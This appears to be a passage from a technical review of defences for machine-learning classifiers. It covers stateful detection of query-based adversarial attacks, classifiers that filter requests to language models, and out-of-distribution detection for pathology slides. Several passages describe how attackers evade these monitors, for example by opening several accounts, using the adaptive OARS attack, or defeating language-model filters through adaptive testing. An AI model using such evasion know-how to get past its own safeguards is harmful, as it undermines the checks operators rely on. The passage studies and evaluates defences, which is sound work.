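Facebook's spam system, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message got it through. An attack has to get past all the layers, whereas the adaptive tests on images usually involved one classifier and one guard.

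### Watching for an attack in progress

An attacker who can't see a model's parameters can still search for an adversarial example by sending the model an input, noting the answer, changing the input slightly and trying again. This search can take tens of thousands of very similar queries. Stateful detection records past queries and looks for this pattern, so it can raise an alarm before the attacker succeeds.

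An early detector looked for attacks by comparing the queries from each account, so an attacker could avoid it by opening several accounts. Blacklight, a later system, compares every query with short fingerprints of earlier queries, kept in a record shared across accounts. It can mistake innocent queries that resemble each other, such as successive frames from a security camera, for an attack.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, add a second test to distinguish an attacker's queries from camera frames. The first phase rounds pixel values in steps of 80 on the 0 to 255 scale and compares randomly chosen stretches of the image with those of earlier queries. A secret random shift in the rounding makes it harder for an attacker to work out which changes would go undetected. Once at least 15 similar queries have accumulated, the second phase takes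 the class the classifier assigned to the first and examines the probability it gave that class for each query. These probabilities tend to drift during an attack, because the attack uses each answer to choose its next query, while those for camera frames should vary without a trend.

The second phase measures this with the Ljung–Box test. For n queries and lags 1 to m, its statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ² / (n − k), summed over k = 1 to m

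where ρₖ is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart. Suppose n is 15 and the test uses only the first lag. A correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6, which unrelated values would reach about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives Q = 0.7, which they would reach about 39% of the time. The system raises an alarm below 2.5%, so it would flag only the first sequence.

Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among thousands of ordinary images and camera frames. The table gives averages over five attacks, in percent.

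| System | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, detected | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97 | 31 | 91 | 42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Two-phase system | 100 | 0 | 100 | 6 |

For this experiment, the paper defines both figures as shares of the flagged queries. That can't be right, because the two shares would then have to add up to 100%, and the figures are 100% and 6%. The paper's earlier definitions, which match the detection and false-alarm rates used here, fit the numbers better.

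Detection took an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, while two of the attacks normally need between 20,000 and 35,000 to succeed, so a service would have plenty of time to block the account. The 6% false-alarm rate would still be a heavy burden on a busy service. It may be lower where fewer inputs resemble each other, since nearly 2,000 of the 7,000 innocent images in the test were camera frames, which tend to be similar. In a separate test on whole sequences, the system flagged none of the 300 innocent ones per dataset, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

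Lee and colleagues also claim that the system withstands OARS, an adaptive attack that first probes how much random change it needs to avoid detection. OARS produced no adversarial example against the system within 50,000 queries, whereas against Blacklight it succeeded on 35% or 55% of ImageNet images, depending on the attack it was combined with. This is encouraging, but the test used only 20 images per dataset, so it could easily have missed a true success rate of up to 14%. On CIFAR-10, OARS also failed against Blacklight, so the result there is weak evidence about the new system. The test also covered only the system's first phase, and none of the attacks was designed to hide the drift that the second phase is meant to detect. The further claim that any adaptive attack would need too much noise to be useful is a conjecture.

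Query monitoring protects best against automated searches on a model that its owner keeps private. Someone who attacks a downloaded copy of the model, as Nasr and colleagues did with Magika, needs few or no queries to the real system. A person who edits phishing pages by hand may not send long runs of near-identical queries either. The experiments on query monitoring used standard image sets and two camera feeds, with no traffic from a live service.

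### Filters in front of language models

Developers also put classifiers in front of language models to stop harmful requests. The guarded model writes text instead of assigning labels, but the operator faces the same tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms, which here are refusals of harmless requests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe one classifier that reads the request and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. They trained both on examples that language models generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

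An increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 380 more refusals per 100,000 requests. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most ten of those refusals could be justified. A developer may accept this when the harm is severe, and the rate is far lower than the 5% common in image tests. Measuring refusals on real traffic avoids relying on a test set that contains only easy harmless requests, though outsiders can't check the figure. Filters of this kind have also failed under adaptive testing.

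### Unfamiliar slides in pathology

Hospitals also have reason to want a guard, because a classifier trained to tell two common lung cancers apart will label a rare third type as one of those two. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector called ZIO for such cases. ZIO uses existing models that turn tissue images and text into vectors in the same space, much as CLIP does for photographs.

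For each known class c, ZIO builds one vector from phrases that name the disease and another from a single example slide. It averages the two and scales the result to length 1, which gives a reference vector w_c. If z is the vector of a new slide, also of length 1, the score is

s(x) = max_c z · w_c

and the detector rejects the slide if the score is too low. Nothing needs training, which matters for rare diseases with only a dozen slides.

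Kahya and colleagues evaluated ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five public collections. With the two common lung cancers as the familiar classes, its AUROC was over 97% for lung tissue without cancer, including benign conditions that resemble it. For rare lung cancers it was 87.0%. They say that ZIO beat the other detectors by 10% to 20%, but on the rare cancers it led the Mahalanobis score by only 7.4 points. Some of its lead elsewhere may come from how the other detectors were tested. Kahya and colleagues ran them on an image network adapted to read these vectors. They chose this setup, which is unusual in pathology, because most of the detectors were designed for image networks.

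If the scores of familiar and rare cancers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 87% that rejected 5% of familiar slides would catch only about 48% of the rare ones. At that setting, detection rates for other organs varied widely. ZIO caught 95% of brain tumours but 62% of uterine cancers from the same collection. These are averages over 30 random choices of the example slide, and the rate for uterine cancers typically moved by 11 points from one choice to another. A hospital would have to choose its example slides carefully and check the result on its own cases.

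Kahya and colleagues tested their detector on stored slides with known diagnoses, which is a sensible first stage, but they report no test in clinical use. A trial in a working laboratory would also have to measure how many slides the detector sends back to pathologists, how often its alarms are justified, and whether pathologists then make fewer mistakes.
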